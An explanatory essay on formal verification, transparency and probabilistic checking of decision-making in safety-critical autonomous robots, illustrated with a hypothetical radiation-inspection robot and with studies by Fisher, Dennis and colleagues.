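# Transparency and verification of decisions made by safety-critical autonomous systems under uncertainty

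## Why decisions that cannot be listed in advance must be open to checking

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, without direct human intervention, using current information about its situation. Engineers build such systems for work that is dangerous, distant or too changeable for a fixed script, in places such as nuclear stores, city streets and the surface of Mars. A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure someone, or do grave environmental or financial damage. Its makers must then give regulators and users *assurance*, which is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that the system is acceptably safe. Much of that evidence concerns what the system does, but for autonomous systems, many engineers and some regulators also want evidence about how it decides what to do.

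Consider a robot that inspects drums in a radioactive waste store. It drives along the aisles between the racks, photographs each drum, measures radiation and reports rust or leaks. At the mouth of aisle 7 it takes three readings of the dose rate: 7, 9 and 12 millisieverts per hour. The operator has set a limit of 10, because a person may have to walk in and fetch the robot if it breaks down. Two readings permit entry and one forbids it. The robot can go in, wait and measure again, or turn back, and nobody is at the controls. (The robot, the store and the numbers are inventions for illustration.)

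Researchers have modelled systems much like it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that patrols four waypoints in a nuclear store under two dose thresholds. Above the lower threshold it slows down, and above the higher one it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), a simulated rover looks for leaks in waste barrels and abandons its mission when gamma radiation is high. In *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022), a similar rover retreats for decontamination at a reading of 250, a deliberately arbitrary figure. In each case, somebody decided in advance how the robot should respond to a given reading. The difficult questions are whether the reading is right and what to do when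 the planned response does not fit the situation.

### From a reading to a movement

Several steps separate the reading from the movement. A detector produces a number. Software combines it with earlier readings and a map to update the robot's beliefs, which are stored statements such as "the dose rate in aisle 7 is under the limit". The *decision component* uses these beliefs and the robot's goals to choose an action, and motor controllers turn the action into movement. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) divides the middle steps more finely. Perception interprets the inputs, reflection keeps a running model of the surroundings, goal management picks the goals that matter now, and planning works out the actions. The paper adds a fifth function, self-adaptation, by which the system adjusts its own goals and methods over time.

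A requirement has to hold across every part of an autonomous system. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering institute IEEE, gives the example of an instruction to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. This instruction means different things for the software that detects a pedestrian in sensor signals, the part that decides to stop, and the brakes. Engineers may be able to check each part and still struggle to combine the results into a claim about the whole system.

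The inspection robot's rust detector is a *learned component*, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on photographs. The decision component could also be learned, or it could be a *BDI agent*, a program that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted).

The three readings at aisle 7 may disagree simply because radioactive decay is random, so even a stationary detector in a constant field gives varying counts. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, chance variation that remains however much anyone knows about the store. The detector may also have drifted out of calibration, or a drum may have split since the last survey. Uncertainty of this kind is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge, and it includes situations nobody thought of. A hundred more readings would give a more precise average, but if the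 detector reads 30 per cent low, that average would still be about 30 per cent too low.

Designers try to limit uncertainty by stating the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The car industry calls this statement the *operational design domain*, and for cars it covers matters such as time of day and type of road. For a nuclear inspection robot, it might specify dry floors, a surveyed layout and a maximum dose rate. A proof or calculation also depends on an *environment model*, the set of assumptions it makes about the outside world. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a nuclear inspection robot whose safety is monitored by a mathematically verified software agent. The mission assumptions include stable radiation levels once the robot is in the room and a detailed map of inspection points. If the radiation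 levels changed, any part of the safety argument that depends on their stability would no longer hold, even if the proof itself contained no errors.

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and *validation* means checking that those requirements suit its purpose. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof or an exhaustive search of a model or program. In *model checking*, for example, a tool automatically searches every reachable state of a model for violations of a property. *Transparency* means giving a particular person honest information about the causes of a decision, in a form that person can use. *Explainability* is transparency that non-experts can use.

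### Fisher's argument

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, 2021), the slides of a workshop talk by the Manchester computer scientist Michael Fisher, gives a compact argument for looking inside the decision component. The argument can be laid out as the following premises and conclusion.

1. Current certification often assumes a finite set of hazards, which engineers can identify beforehand and which will not change over the life of the system.
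2. In a predictable and known environment engineers can list all the decisions the system might need to make, and program the answers.
3. In an uncertain environment they cannot complete the list.
4. So for a critical system in an uncertain environment they must verify the decision-making process itself, including why it chooses as it does.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) had already set out the assumptions in the first premise. It also pointed out that if a system keeps learning in service, engineers are unsure how the machine itself will behave as well as what its environment will look like.

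An incomplete list of situations is a reason to check the decision-making only if the check covers situations missing from the list. The slides leave this premise unstated, but it is often true. A rule such as "enter an aisle only if every recent reading is under the limit" is short, and it determines what the robot does for combinations of readings that nobody wrote down. An engineer who verifies the rule checks all those cases at once.

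However, the rule covers only what the robot's beliefs can express. If the program has no belief about standing water, the decision component cannot distinguish a flooded aisle from a dry one, and a proof over every possible combination of beliefs will miss the difference. Leahy and colleagues point out that nobody can model an unknown aspect of the environment, so designers fall back on expectations about what could happen. Verifying the decision process therefore reduces the problem of the incomplete list, but what remains depends on how accurate the beliefs are and what they can represent. This is a real gain, though a smaller one than Fisher's "we can be certain about this" might suggest on its own. He pairs the proof with simulation of the lower-level controllers and practical tests of the whole system.

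Operators also need to know the system's reasons for a decision, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that breaks the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit with a car that speeds because, on its beliefs, speeding is the best or only way to avoid an accident. A speed camera would record the same offence in both cases. Likewise, an operator who finds the robot standing in a radiation field of 12 millisieverts per hour does not yet know what, if anything, to fix. The robot may have a faulty detector that needs repair or a bad rule that needs rewriting. If it went in deliberately to look at a leaking drum, the operator has to decide whether such exceptions are welcome. Knowing the reason also helps the operator predict what the robot will do next time, which is hard to do from a single outcome.

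### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous

How far the argument applies depends on the kind of system. Fisher calls a system automatic if it carries out prescribed activities, with any options generally settled in advance. An adaptive system improves its performance using feedback from its environment, typically through continuous control. An autonomous system decides based on its beliefs about the situation at the time, taking into account its internal goals as well as its surroundings.

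*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) uses a robot vacuum cleaner to distinguish automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems. An automatic cleaner follows the same path whatever the conditions. An adaptive one might spend longer on the dirtiest area. An autonomous one could do either, or could leave the floor alone to avoid waking someone. An owner who comes home to a dirty floor cannot tell from the floor whether the autonomous cleaner chose well, falsely believed that somebody was asleep, or had a flat battery. An automatic cleaner would not have skipped the floor because of a false belief, since its path does not depend on whether anyone is asleep.

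The boundaries between these categories are less firm than their names suggest. Luckcuck and colleagues hold that a thermostat makes no decisions. A year earlier, Fisher and colleagues, a group with one author in common, wrote that it does, but that its behaviour is too simple for it to be useful to describe it in terms of goals and beliefs. Leahy and colleagues report no universal agreement on what autonomy is. They class even an intelligent assembly-line robot as automated, because the plant controls the robot's surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict its decisions.

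That last criterion is useful here because it makes the difference between automated and autonomous depend on both the machine and where it operates. The inspection robot would be automated in a store where layout and dose rates never changed, and autonomous in one where drums corrode and people move the racks. The second premise of Fisher's argument describes the first store. The argument no longer applies if a developer can control the environment, which may also be the cheaper option.

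### The white paper of 2021

The vacuum cleaner example comes from a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, published in June 2021. Three of its six authors worked at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear safety regulator; Fisher was one of the other three. The paper makes seven recommendations to developers, intended to supplement existing standards. Some are familiar engineering practices, such as assuring hardware and software together, defining tasks and missions clearly, and tracing each requirement through the design into the deployed system. The paper also recommends that hazard assessments cover ethical risks, such as bias hidden in training data. It advises developers to combine proof, simulation and physical tests, use the strongest methods on the components that matter most to safety, and continue checking while the system runs.

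The paper's fourth recommendation is that autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". Where a component makes executive decisions about what the system should do, people must be able to understand why the system made a decision and verify that it will make the correct one in all circumstances. The requirement is lighter where a component interprets sensor data. Developers should minimise wrong interpretations and ensure that any that occur do not lead to unsafe behaviour. If they cannot achieve this directly, they should put a "governor", a more analysable component, between the interpreting component and the rest of the system.

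In the store, entering aisle 7 is an executive decision, and the camera software's classification of the path as clear is an interpretation. A governor might reject that interpretation whenever the laser scanner detects an obstacle.

In the white paper *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) accept that strong mathematical analysis might not be possible for low-level decisions such as image classification, but they think strong verification and transparency are both possible and essential for high-level choices. They therefore advise developers to choose how to implement autonomy much as they would choose a programming language for a safety-critical program, with ease of verification as a key factor. This favours agent-based designs over machine learning, limits opaque statistical methods to tasks that need them, and all but rules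 out learning after deployment.

This division is sensible, but a verified decision component makes the correct choice only relative to the information it has, and much of that information comes from the parts held to a less strict requirement. If the detector reads too low, the robot can enter a dangerous aisle even though its decision component reasoned correctly. The division also assumes that interpreting and deciding are separate, which is not the case in a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

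### Whether existing safety engineering is enough

Fisher names the view he opposes: that analysing autonomous systems is a straightforward application of existing approaches, with nothing new about it. Put so baldly it is an easy target, but there is a better version. Safety engineers need not foresee every cause of an accident if they can limit what any accident does. A robot too light to tip a drum will not tip one, whether its software is sound, faulty or under a hacker's control. A wall between the robot and the workers protects them from decisions that nobody predicted. (A more radical view, that good outcomes are all the evidence anyone needs, depends on how much testing can establish.)

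The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States reason partly in this way in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper that sets out principles but no requirements. They expect redundancy, diversity and independent layers of defence to still apply to AI, so that safety never depends wholly on one element. They suggest pairing AI with the simplest possible technology to stop unknown failures from causing harm. One of their examples is a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling hazardous material, where the risk that an AI system damages the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that human operators would avoid.

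Where such a layer exists, Fisher's conclusion is much weaker, because people's safety no longer depends on the decision component. The regulators do not assume that one always exists. They note that existing standards were not written with AI in mind, so developers must work out which parts apply and how to handle the gaps, and that in some uses conventional technology may be unable to prevent the consequences of an AI failure. Part of the difficulty is the *fallback action*, the simpler and safer action that a system takes when it can no longer trust normal operation. This is usually to stop. In the model of Abeywickrama and colleagues, the robot stops above the higher radiation threshold and then stays in strong radiation until it recovers or somebody retrieves it. Whether stopping is safe depends on the situation, so choosing it still requires the kind of judgement that the fallback was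 meant to make unnecessary.

Harel and colleagues go further than the regulators and argue that extra sensors, dedicated safety components and more test cases cannot meet the challenge. The number of possible situations grows exponentially as conditions combine, and new kinds of object and event keep appearing. Even with a valet-parking robot, they observe, a customer could reasonably ask whether it would discover a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath, and what it would do then. They argue from examples, mainly about the next generation of systems, and do not establish how many present systems their argument applies to. A developer has to settle whether it applies to a particular system in that system's *safety case*, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

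### Whether a list of forbidden actions could be complete

Another objection to Fisher's conclusion is that, although situations are endless, the robot can only drive, turn, stop, measure and take pictures. Perhaps somebody could list everything it must never do, even if nobody can list everything the store might contain. It must not touch a drum, pass a closed barrier, move fast near a person or enter an aisle above the dose limit. A *runtime monitor*, a separate program that watches a running system for breaches of a stated property, could check the robot's behaviour against this list, and the decision component could then be opaque.

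The objection is logically correct. An incomplete list of situations does not imply an incomplete list of prohibitions, and none of Fisher's premises links the two. But the list of prohibitions takes work to write and to follow. Fisher and colleagues call such prohibitions negative regulations and warn that they can be hard to list, since human operators know the obvious ones and rulebooks tend to leave them out. A pilot would notice at once if a wing came off, so no rule tells the pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has two wings, but somebody would have to design that check into software. The list might be complete, or nearly so, for a machine with a narrow task in a simple store, but it is hard to see how anyone would know whether it was complete for a care robot in a private home.

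Prohibitions also depend on facts. The robot can obey "never enter an aisle above the limit" only by relying on some belief about the dose rate, so the monitor is subject to the same uncertainty in the three readings. A machine can also satisfy every prohibition by doing nothing. Fisher and colleagues observe that an automated air traffic system could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding all aircraft. Similarly, a robot that never leaves its charger breaks no prohibition. The operator therefore has to require some minimum of useful work, which again involves choices that the prohibitions do not settle.

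Sometimes every available option breaks a rule. Fisher and colleagues describe a failing drone that can either cross a geofence (a virtual boundary) around unpopulated land or respect the boundary and crash where people live. It should cross, and the operator should tell air traffic control. For such cases they propose a layer of principles, often ranked by priority, above the ordinary rules. A robot in the store faces a similar conflict if its battery is dying in a hot aisle where it must not stay, and the only way out passes too close to a worker.

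A monitor does not resolve such conflicts by itself. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor detects that a vehicle's brakes are weakening but cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Fisher criticises developers who build a system, let it act freely and rely on a monitor to flag trouble, but he does not reject monitors, and the white paper recommends them. The list of forbidden actions can settle some decisions, but not the choice among permitted actions or the conflicts between rules. These remaining decisions may be few for a slow, light robot behind a shield wall, but they make up most of driving in traffic.

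### Proof without understanding, explanation without correctness

The white paper calls for both transparency and verification, but a system can easily have one without the other. Suppose an optimisation program computes the robot's behaviour as a table of 200,000 rows, each pairing a combination of beliefs with an action. A checking tool goes through every row and confirms that none sends the robot into an aisle where any recent reading exceeds the limit. That completes the verification for this requirement. Then the store manager asks why the robot turned back from aisle 3 on Tuesday, when all the readings were around 4, and the only explanation anyone can give is the row number. Fisher and colleagues are right that verifying a system requires knowledge of how it works, but here access to the table provides that knowledge without anyone having to understand the table.

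Suppose a single rule replaces the table, and the robot enters an aisle if the average of the last three readings is below 10. At aisle 7 the readings are 7, 9 and 12, which average about 9.3, so the robot enters and reports that reason. The explanation is accurate, and a visitor could follow it. But if the requirement is that no reading may exceed the limit, the decision is still wrong, because one reading was 12. Transparency makes this error easy to find, but someone has to check the decision against the requirement.

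Verification can establish, before the robot enters the store, how it will choose in cases that have not yet arisen, and mainly engineers use the results. Transparency often concerns a decision already made. Because the person asking about that decision may be an operator, an investigator or an injured worker, it helps to define levels of transparency, as the standard IEEE 7001 does.

A decision can be transparent and verified and still be bad. Suppose the operator's written requirement really did concern the average. The one-line rule then meets the requirement, and everyone understands the rule. Whether an average protects the person who may have to walk in and fetch the robot is a question for validation. The answer depends on where in the aisle the hot spots are and how long that person would have to stand beside them.

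## Proving what a rule-based decision-maker will choose

Fisher concluded that engineers must verify how a critical system in an uncertain environment makes its decisions. This requires a design that separates decision-making from the rest of the system. Fisher and his collaborators therefore give the high-level choices to a small belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent and leave perception and movement to other software.

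### The hybrid design

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) describe a system with three layers: hardware at the bottom, continuous control in the middle, and the agent on top. In an unmanned aircraft, the agent chooses a destination and the autopilot can then fly there. The agent acts again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens. Fisher combines proof, simulation and practical tests according to these layers, and formally verifies only the agent.

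*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies a similar division to a rover in a nuclear waste store. Neural networks do only narrow jobs, such as classifying camera images. The BDI agent chooses the next waypoint, using plans that people wrote beforehand for that mission.

A program has to turn the sensor readings into the agent's beliefs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) uses a separate one, called an abstraction engine. In the paper's satellite system, the control software works with a fuel pressure such as 65.3, but the agent learns only whether a thruster is broken. In the inspection robot, a similar program would determine whether the readings of 7, 9 and 12 produce a belief that the dose is high. Before the agent starts reasoning,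 that program would already have settled whether to use the latest reading, the highest or the average.

An older way to model a machine that both decides and moves is the *hybrid automaton*. Each state contains equations for how quantities such as speed change while the system is in it. Dennis and colleagues argue that this works badly when the decisions are complicated. The values on entering one state depend on the states before it, so a checker usually has to treat the whole system as a unit, and changing one part can invalidate earlier results. The checker also examines a model of the system instead of the program that engineers will install. However, hybrid automata do cover physical movement, which checking the agent alone leaves out.

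### How the agent runs

The agents in these studies are written in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents. The programmer supplies initial beliefs, goals and plans, and the agent then repeats a cycle. It adds or removes beliefs based on new information from the abstraction engine and reads any messages, such as a request from the operator. It then selects an intention and a plan whose conditions hold, and carries out the next step of that plan, which may be a physical action, a new goal or a change of belief. Because the cycle repeats after each step, a belief that arrives halfway through a plan can trigger a different plan.

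A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. For the inspection robot, a simplified plan might be:

`+!inspect : { B uninspected, B path_clear } ← enter`

The trigger, `+!inspect`, occurs when the agent gains the goal of inspecting a drum. The guard, in braces, requires two beliefs, that the drum is uninspected and that the path is clear. The body is the action of entering the aisle, which the agent hands to the control software. Because each choice follows from named beliefs and a named plan, a log of them can also be used to build explanations.

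### Checking the agent against any input

Fisher, Dennis and Webster's method begins with a list of every input the agent could receive. Engineers can get much of this list from the abstraction engine's code. They then model-check the agent in an unrestricted environment, where any combination of the listed inputs may arrive whenever the inputs can change. They don't have to specify how likely a combination is or whether it makes physical sense. If the agent follows a rule under every combination, it will also follow that rule in any real store that supplies only the listed inputs.

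An unrestricted environment is less helpful for showing that the robot gets anything done, because the path might never clear, and then no robot could reach the drum. Engineers therefore add assumptions as explicit logical statements, for instance that a blocked path eventually clears, and derive further results from them. Dennis and colleagues regard this explicitness as a main advantage, because the assumptions in a detailed simulation of the world are embedded in the model's code, where users and even modellers may overlook them.

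The checking tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), extends Java PathFinder, which runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine that can go back to an earlier point and take a different branch. The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can examine the agent program that will run. A stand-in environment supplies the inputs by random choice, and AJPF explores every outcome of each choice. If it finds an execution that breaks the property, it returns that execution as a counterexample. This is typically much slower than checking an abstract model, but it avoids the risk that the model and the program differ.

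The properties are written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. The symbol □ means "at all future moments" and ◇ means "at some future moment". AJPF adds operators for the contents of an agent's mind, in the limited sense of its stored data. **B** means that the agent believes a statement, **G** that it has a goal and **A** that it has taken an action. **I** means that it intends something, which requires both a goal and a selected plan for achieving it. "The robot never enters while it believes the dose is high" becomes:

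□(**A** enter → ¬**B** dose_high)

### Two rules and eight combinations

Suppose the agent has two rules. Rule 1 is to enter if the drum is uninspected and the path is clear, as in the plan above. Rule 2 is to retreat if the dose is high. The rules depend on three beliefs, each present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations when the agent chooses.

| Drum uninspected | Path clear | Dose high | Original rules permit | Corrected rules permit |
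|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | enter or retreat | retreat |
| yes | yes | no | enter | enter |
| yes | no | yes | retreat | retreat |
| yes | no | no | nothing | nothing |
| no | yes | yes | retreat | retreat |
| no | yes | no | nothing | nothing |
| no | no | yes | retreat | retreat |
| no | no | no | nothing | nothing |

The checker finds a violation in the top row. Both rules apply there, and nothing in the program gives retreat priority. A tester who tried a high dose only with the path blocked would have missed the violation. The engineer adds "dose not believed high" to the guard of Rule 1 and runs the check again. The property now holds in all eight cases.

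She could instead have removed the violation by making the agent try Rule 2 first. But the program's safety would then depend on the order of its rules, which a colleague might later change without realising that it mattered.

The table also shows that in three combinations neither rule applies and the robot does nothing, a problem the property does not cover. If the path to an uninspected drum is blocked, the operator would presumably want to know. The engineer needs another property, for instance that whenever the drum is uninspected, the robot eventually either inspects it or reports that it cannot. The present rules do not satisfy this property.

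### Search and rescue, satellites and cruise control

Real agents make sequences of choices, so the checker has to track how beliefs change from one action to the next. Dennis and colleagues tried the method on three systems, beginning with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. They verified that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty, and that if it never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares.

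Neither result establishes that the robot will find anybody. A separate theorem prover showed that the robot eventually finds the person under three added assumptions: the sensors detect a person exactly when there is one in the robot's square, the motors take the robot where it believes it is, and the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

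They extended the example to two robots, a searcher that reports a survivor's position and a lifter that clears the rubble. They checked each agent separately, allowing any message to arrive, and then combined the results, assuming that every message from the searcher reaches the lifter. They could not prove that the lifter would ever believe the survivor was free, because its sensors might never report that the rubble was gone. They did prove that once the lifter believes a survivor is at some position, it eventually either intends to free that person or believes the person is free.

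The satellite study is the most informative of the three because the researchers used code that had not been written with verification in mind. The satellites had to move into formation, and each had three thrusters with two fuel lines per thruster, so the agent could switch lines after a rupture. The team had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware faults, and on physical models that they could push off course by hand. Dennis and colleagues give running times only for this study, measured on a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory. Each state they count combines the program's situation with progress towards satisfying or breaking the property.

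| Agent and conditions | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | If it receives a plan and the plan works, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster may fail | The same, provided that switching fuel lines also works and the fault never forces it to abort | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any thruster may fail | If it receives a plan, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
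| Follower in a formation | It reports that it is in position only if it believes so | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| Leader, one formation | It never believes it has given the left-hand position to two satellites | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Leader, changing formations | If all satellites respond, then after a square it eventually believes they have formed a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The checks found mistakes that testing had missed. For example, the original plans did not cover a satellite that had already aborted its manoeuvre when news of another broken thruster arrived, or one whose repaired thruster was reported broken again. The programmers added plans for these cases. Fisher, Dennis and Webster also mention that a message arriving during a repair could leave the satellite trying to move to two places at once. Testers are most likely to miss faults like these, which depend on the order and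 timing of events, and exhaustive search is most useful for finding them.

The cruise-control study combined the agent check with a proof about physical movement. Loos and colleagues had already used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to analyse cars that keep a safe distance, using their positions, speeds, braking limits and reaction times. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent with additional aims, such as driving at the speed limit and keeping to the left as the UK's Highway Code requires. They verified that it accelerates only when it believes the distance to the car in front is safe, and changes lane only when it believes the change is safe. The additional aims therefore do not lead the agent to break the conditions on which the KeYmaera proof depends. The argument still assumes that the software supplying these beliefs correctly calculates what is safe.

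AJPF also tried inputs in which the driver was braking and accelerating at once. These are worth checking because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, a faulty sensor could send them.

### A robot that checks its own short plans

Engineers run AJPF before a system goes into service. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller model checker that runs inside a robot and makes plans while the robot drives. The robot, which is not a BDI agent, drives straight until its laser scanner detects an obstacle. The checker then builds a model with 15 states, most of them positions the robot could reach by driving straight or turning 90 degrees.

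The robot's software marks which of these states are safe and which have a clear way ahead, then gives the checker the claim that no path stays safe until it reaches a clear way ahead. If such a path exists, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the robot uses it as its plan. Plans have two to four steps. A two-step plan might be to turn left and drive on. If the robot is boxed in on both sides, it turns twice in the same direction and goes back the way it came.

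In an earlier attempt with a standard model checker, the check took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and passing messages took about three seconds. Chandler and colleagues avoided this delay by writing the checker into the robot's own code. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the slowest plan took 21.62 milliseconds, and the deadline was 100 milliseconds.

They compared the robot with a simple reactive controller that looks only one step ahead. In 45 runs of each method in a cul-de-sac, the checking robot had no collisions and the reactive one had three. A difference that small could easily be chance, but the checking robot also took significantly shorter paths. In two further comparisons, in which each robot roamed a small arena for five minutes at a time, the reactive robot had six collisions in total and the checking robot again had none. The baseline is weak, though,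 and the method assumes that nothing in the surroundings moves and that errors in sensing and steering stay within set bounds. The robot also has no destination. In the waste store, the method might get the robot out of a dead end between two racks, but it would not be enough on its own if a worker were walking down the aisle.

### When the beliefs are wrong

Even with the corrected rules, the robot can make a wrong decision if its beliefs are wrong. If its detector reads 30 per cent low, a true dose rate of 12 appears as 8.4, and the robot enters without breaking the property. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the same point about verified robot programs in general, and adds that an action's real effect may also differ from its effect in the model.

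Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide the question of whether a system is correct into whether it makes only correct choices given its beliefs, and how accurate those beliefs are. They use their method to check the choices and leave the accuracy to other kinds of analysis. One reason they give for this division is that nobody can model the real world precisely. They also compare the agent with a human pilot. The safety case for an aircraft usually rests on the assumption that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe, without further analysis of the pilot's choices, but an agent's choices can be examined.

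I think the pilot comparison is fair about motives but weaker about competence, because pilots have to check their instruments as well as mean well.

A robot can satisfy a property about its beliefs because it lacks information. If it never switches on its detector, it never believes that the dose is high, so it satisfies the property in every aisle. Gwendolen treats anything the agent has no grounds to believe as not believed, so the corrected guard, "dose not believed high", lets a robot enter when its detector has failed.

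The remedy is to require positive evidence. Dennis and colleagues write their general safety requirement as □**B**¬bad, which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Their English description, that the agent never believes that something bad happens, is weaker, and the robot with the dead detector would satisfy it. For the inspection robot, the engineer could require a belief that the dose is low before entry, and have the abstraction engine supply that belief only after a recent and plausible reading. This deals with missing readings, but a wrong but plausible reading of 8.4 would still let the robot into the aisle, and the engineer needs separate evidence about how often that happens.

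### Requirements that nobody wrote

The checker examines only the properties people give it, and they make mistakes when writing them. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell suggest translating the formulae back into ordinary language, so that operators and others without training in logic can see whether they match what was wanted. Language models might help write the formulae, but *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a 2025 case study in which GPT-5 usually produced formal models with correct syntax, though it remained unresolved whether their meaning was accurate. A formula with correct syntax but the wrong meaning is arguably worse than an obvious error, because the checker will accept it.

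Formalising the requirements can itself expose conflicts between them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster translated three of the UK's Rules of the Air into logic for an unmanned aircraft. One rule requires the aircraft to turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on, and a second forbids right turns near an aerodrome unless the aircraft has been told otherwise. The formulae conflict if the aircraft meets another head-on while turning near an aerodrome, so the agent's programmer has to state that avoiding the collision comes first.

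The list of inputs can also be incomplete. Dennis and colleagues chose the inputs by hand, so "any combination of inputs" currently means any combination of those on the list. They would like to automate the selection so that nobody overlooks an input.

### How far the checking scales

Each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations to check. For a single choice, three beliefs give 8 combinations, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. If all the beliefs can change after every action, three beliefs allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories over just three choices. Because of this growth, known as the *state explosion* problem, a computer twice as fast can handle at most one more belief in the same time.

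In the satellite study, the researchers wanted to show that a satellite would reach its position even if any of its thrusters broke and needed repair. The model became too large to build in a reasonable time, so they checked failures in only one thruster. They also restricted the inputs in most of the other checks, and they call the tool's slowness their most urgent problem.

The researchers mainly address scaling by keeping the agent small. It rarely needs exact sensor values, only whether some threshold has been crossed, and engineers can check several agents one at a time and combine the results by proof. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Luke Muehlhauser asked how the approach would scale. Fisher answered that rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but the proof methods do not scale as well. He hoped that a problem needing 100,000 nodes in another kind of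 model might need only 1,000 rules, or even 100. He also puts planning software in a separate, lower layer, where it proposes several routes for the agent to choose from.

This makes the proof manageable by reducing what it covers. If every route the planner offers passes too close to a drum, the agent can refuse them all only if it has a belief about the distance, and it cannot find a better route that the planner missed. That may be acceptable for an inspection robot with a few dozen rules, but the published running times give little reason to expect the approach to work for an agent that has to handle city traffic.

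### The cost of writing rules by hand

Someone has to write the rules, abstractions and properties, and repeat the work when the task changes. In their textbook on the method, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher concede that formal verification is difficult and time-consuming, and that developers of autonomous systems seldom use it. A learned planner could instead improve from data or simulated practice, including in situations for which no programmer thought to write a rule.

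Defenders answer that writing the rules takes less work than it appears to, because an engineer describes the factors that matter to a decision and does not have to describe what the satellite should do in every possible configuration. Chandler and colleagues argue that learned planners can need several million trial runs and offer no guarantee of a safe action in a situation they have not encountered. But neither they nor Dennis and colleagues compared their own systems with a learned planner, so these studies do not establish which approach requires more resources or performs better on the same task.

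The method can be applied with less work. Many robot programmers already use behaviour trees, which arrange a robot's actions and conditions in a branching structure, and *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that automatically converts them into models for checking. Developers can also write rules only for the decisions that affect safety, as in *Safe-ROS* (2025), where AJPF checks a BDI agent that serves as the robot's safety function. In the waste store, a learned planner could then choose the order of drum visits, while a few verified rules decided whether the robot may enter each aisle.

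## Calculating the probability that a decision leads to harm

Even with verified rules, the inspection robot can enter a hot aisle if a temperature reading is wrong but plausible, and its operator will want to know how often to expect that. *Probabilistic model checking* can be used to calculate this. An engineer builds a model in which events have probabilities and writes a property in temporal logic, such as "the robot eventually enters an aisle above the limit". A tool then computes the probability that the property holds. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, review 25 years of applications, from wireless protocols to airbags. The mature tools they list include PRISM, which they helped to develop, and Storm. Many safety standards already require such numbers because they are based on safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or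 rates of failure.

### Chains and choices

The simplest model is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state, so if the past matters, for instance how long the detector has been running, the modeller has to include it in the state.

Suppose the dose is over the limit on 5% of the robot's attempts to enter an aisle, and the detector misses such a dose 2% of the time. The robot follows its verified rule and enters only if the detector shows a dose under the limit. Each attempt therefore has a probability of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of ending in an unsafe entry. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe entry in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, which may surprise an operator who was told only the probability for a single attempt.

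A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, adds choices to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which is why the calculation above involved no choices.

Suppose now that the robot has photographed a drum and has to leave the aisle. Harm here means stalling in a high-dose spot, where a person must fetch the robot. The chance of stalling there is 2% on the short route and 0.5% on the long route. However, there is also a 10% chance that the long route is blocked, in which case the robot would return to the drum with a low battery and have a 4% chance of stalling on its way out. The total probability of harm on the long route is therefore 0.005 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.009. From the drum, the lowest probability of harm is 0.9%, by the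 long route, and the highest is 2%, by the short route.

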